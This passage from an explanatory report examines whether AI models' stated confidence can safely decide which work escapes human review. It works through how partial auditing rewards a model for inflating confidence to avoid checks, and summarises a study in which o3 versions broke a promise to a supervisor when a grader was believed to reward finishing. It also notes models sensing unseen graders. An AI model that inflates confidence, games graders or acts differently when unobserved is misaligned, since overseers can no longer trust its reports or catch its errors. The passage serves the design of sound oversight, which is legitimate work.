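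Several partial remedies exist. Some outcomes become clear later, as when a prediction comes due or a repair fails. A panel with far more time than usual can judge a small random sample. A model can also write a proof in a form that a computer can check, although a person must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Evaluators can also measure calibration on similar questions that people can judge and assume that it carries over to the rest. This carries the same risk as applying an old correction to new questions, except that nobody can check afterwards whether the assumption held.

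### When the model gains by avoiding review

A proper score rewards honest probabilities only if it applies to every answer. Suppose a developer trains a model on the Brier score but scores only the answers that an overseer checks. The overseer checks every answer marked below 90%, but accepts the rest and audits only 5% of them. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Stating 90% gives an expected penalty of 0.25 if the answer is audited, but that happens only one time in 20, so the average penalty is 0.0125 and training would favor overstating confidence.

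Multiplying the penalty by 20 for randomly audited answers restores the average penalty of 0.25 and makes 70% the better report again. But the advantage of honesty is only 0.04, so any other reward for avoiding review that is worth more than this, such as a bonus for finishing tasks without human help, would make overstating confidence worthwhile.

Random audits still protect the overseer to some extent. If a model routinely reports 90% confidence in answers that deserve 70%, audits will show that answers marked 90% are right less often than that, and recalibration will lower the figure. But recalibration can't separate the inflated answers from those that deserved 90%, so the overseer would have to check more of the answers marked 90%. Stated confidence may blur that distinction even without an incentive to inflate it, since it partly reflects how readily a model stands by its answer.

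### When the model behaves differently under test

An audit record is a poor guide if the model behaves differently when it expects to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model's behavior depends on what it thinks a grader wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training.

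They trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what different people and systems prefer. In one experiment, the documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who want honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

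| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version can't simply have been following its developers, because the leaders' wishes were always the opposite of the grader's. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, had a similar result. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

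The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues caution that training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways, and they didn't measure confidence. Still, a model that states whatever confidence a grader would reward could be perfectly calibrated on every graded test, and the results wouldn't show what confidence it would state when it expected no grading. Højmark and colleagues expect this kind of model to fail where oversight is absent or flawed, which includes the work an overseer most wants to delegate.

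Reading the model's reasoning may not answer the question. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned.

The best reply is to audit real work, chosen at random after the model has finished it. A model may recognize a separate test, but it can't know which pieces of real work someone will later audit. The guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues relies on the same unpredictability. However, a model might still recognize work that nobody can judge, or behave well until a rare opportunity that the audits have never covered. In those cases, an overseer has to rely on limited permissions and other safeguards rather than a calibration record.

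### Which work could go unchecked

Verified confidence could release work from individual checks if the cases are numerous and similar, if someone can judge a random sample of them soon afterwards, and if each error does limited and separate harm. Some kinds of work come closer to this than others:

| Work | Obstacle | What verified confidence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling data, sorting documents | Few, if categories are clear | Release the most confident answers, with spot checks |
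| Questions about financial reports | Expert time for judging samples | Release a minority, about a quarter in Cho and Sun's test |
| Software changes | Hidden faults, weak confidence | Set the order of review |
| Proofs and research findings | Costly or uncertain judgments | Release only parts that a reliable program can check |
| Large payments, deleting records, security settings | Rare, severe losses | Add a warning, but never replace approval |

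Coding agents illustrate why the third row uses confidence only to set the order of review. Agents are usually overconfident, and recalibrated estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex would mostly be close to its 35% success rate. At that rate, accepting a patch unchecked is worthwhile only if a missed failure costs less than about 1.5 times as much as a check.

Even when every answer must eventually be checked, confidence can help an overseer with limited time decide which to check first. An overseer with time to check 400 of Model B's answers would find about 120 errors by choosing at random and 240 by choosing answers marked 60%. This works even if the stated percentages are unreliable.
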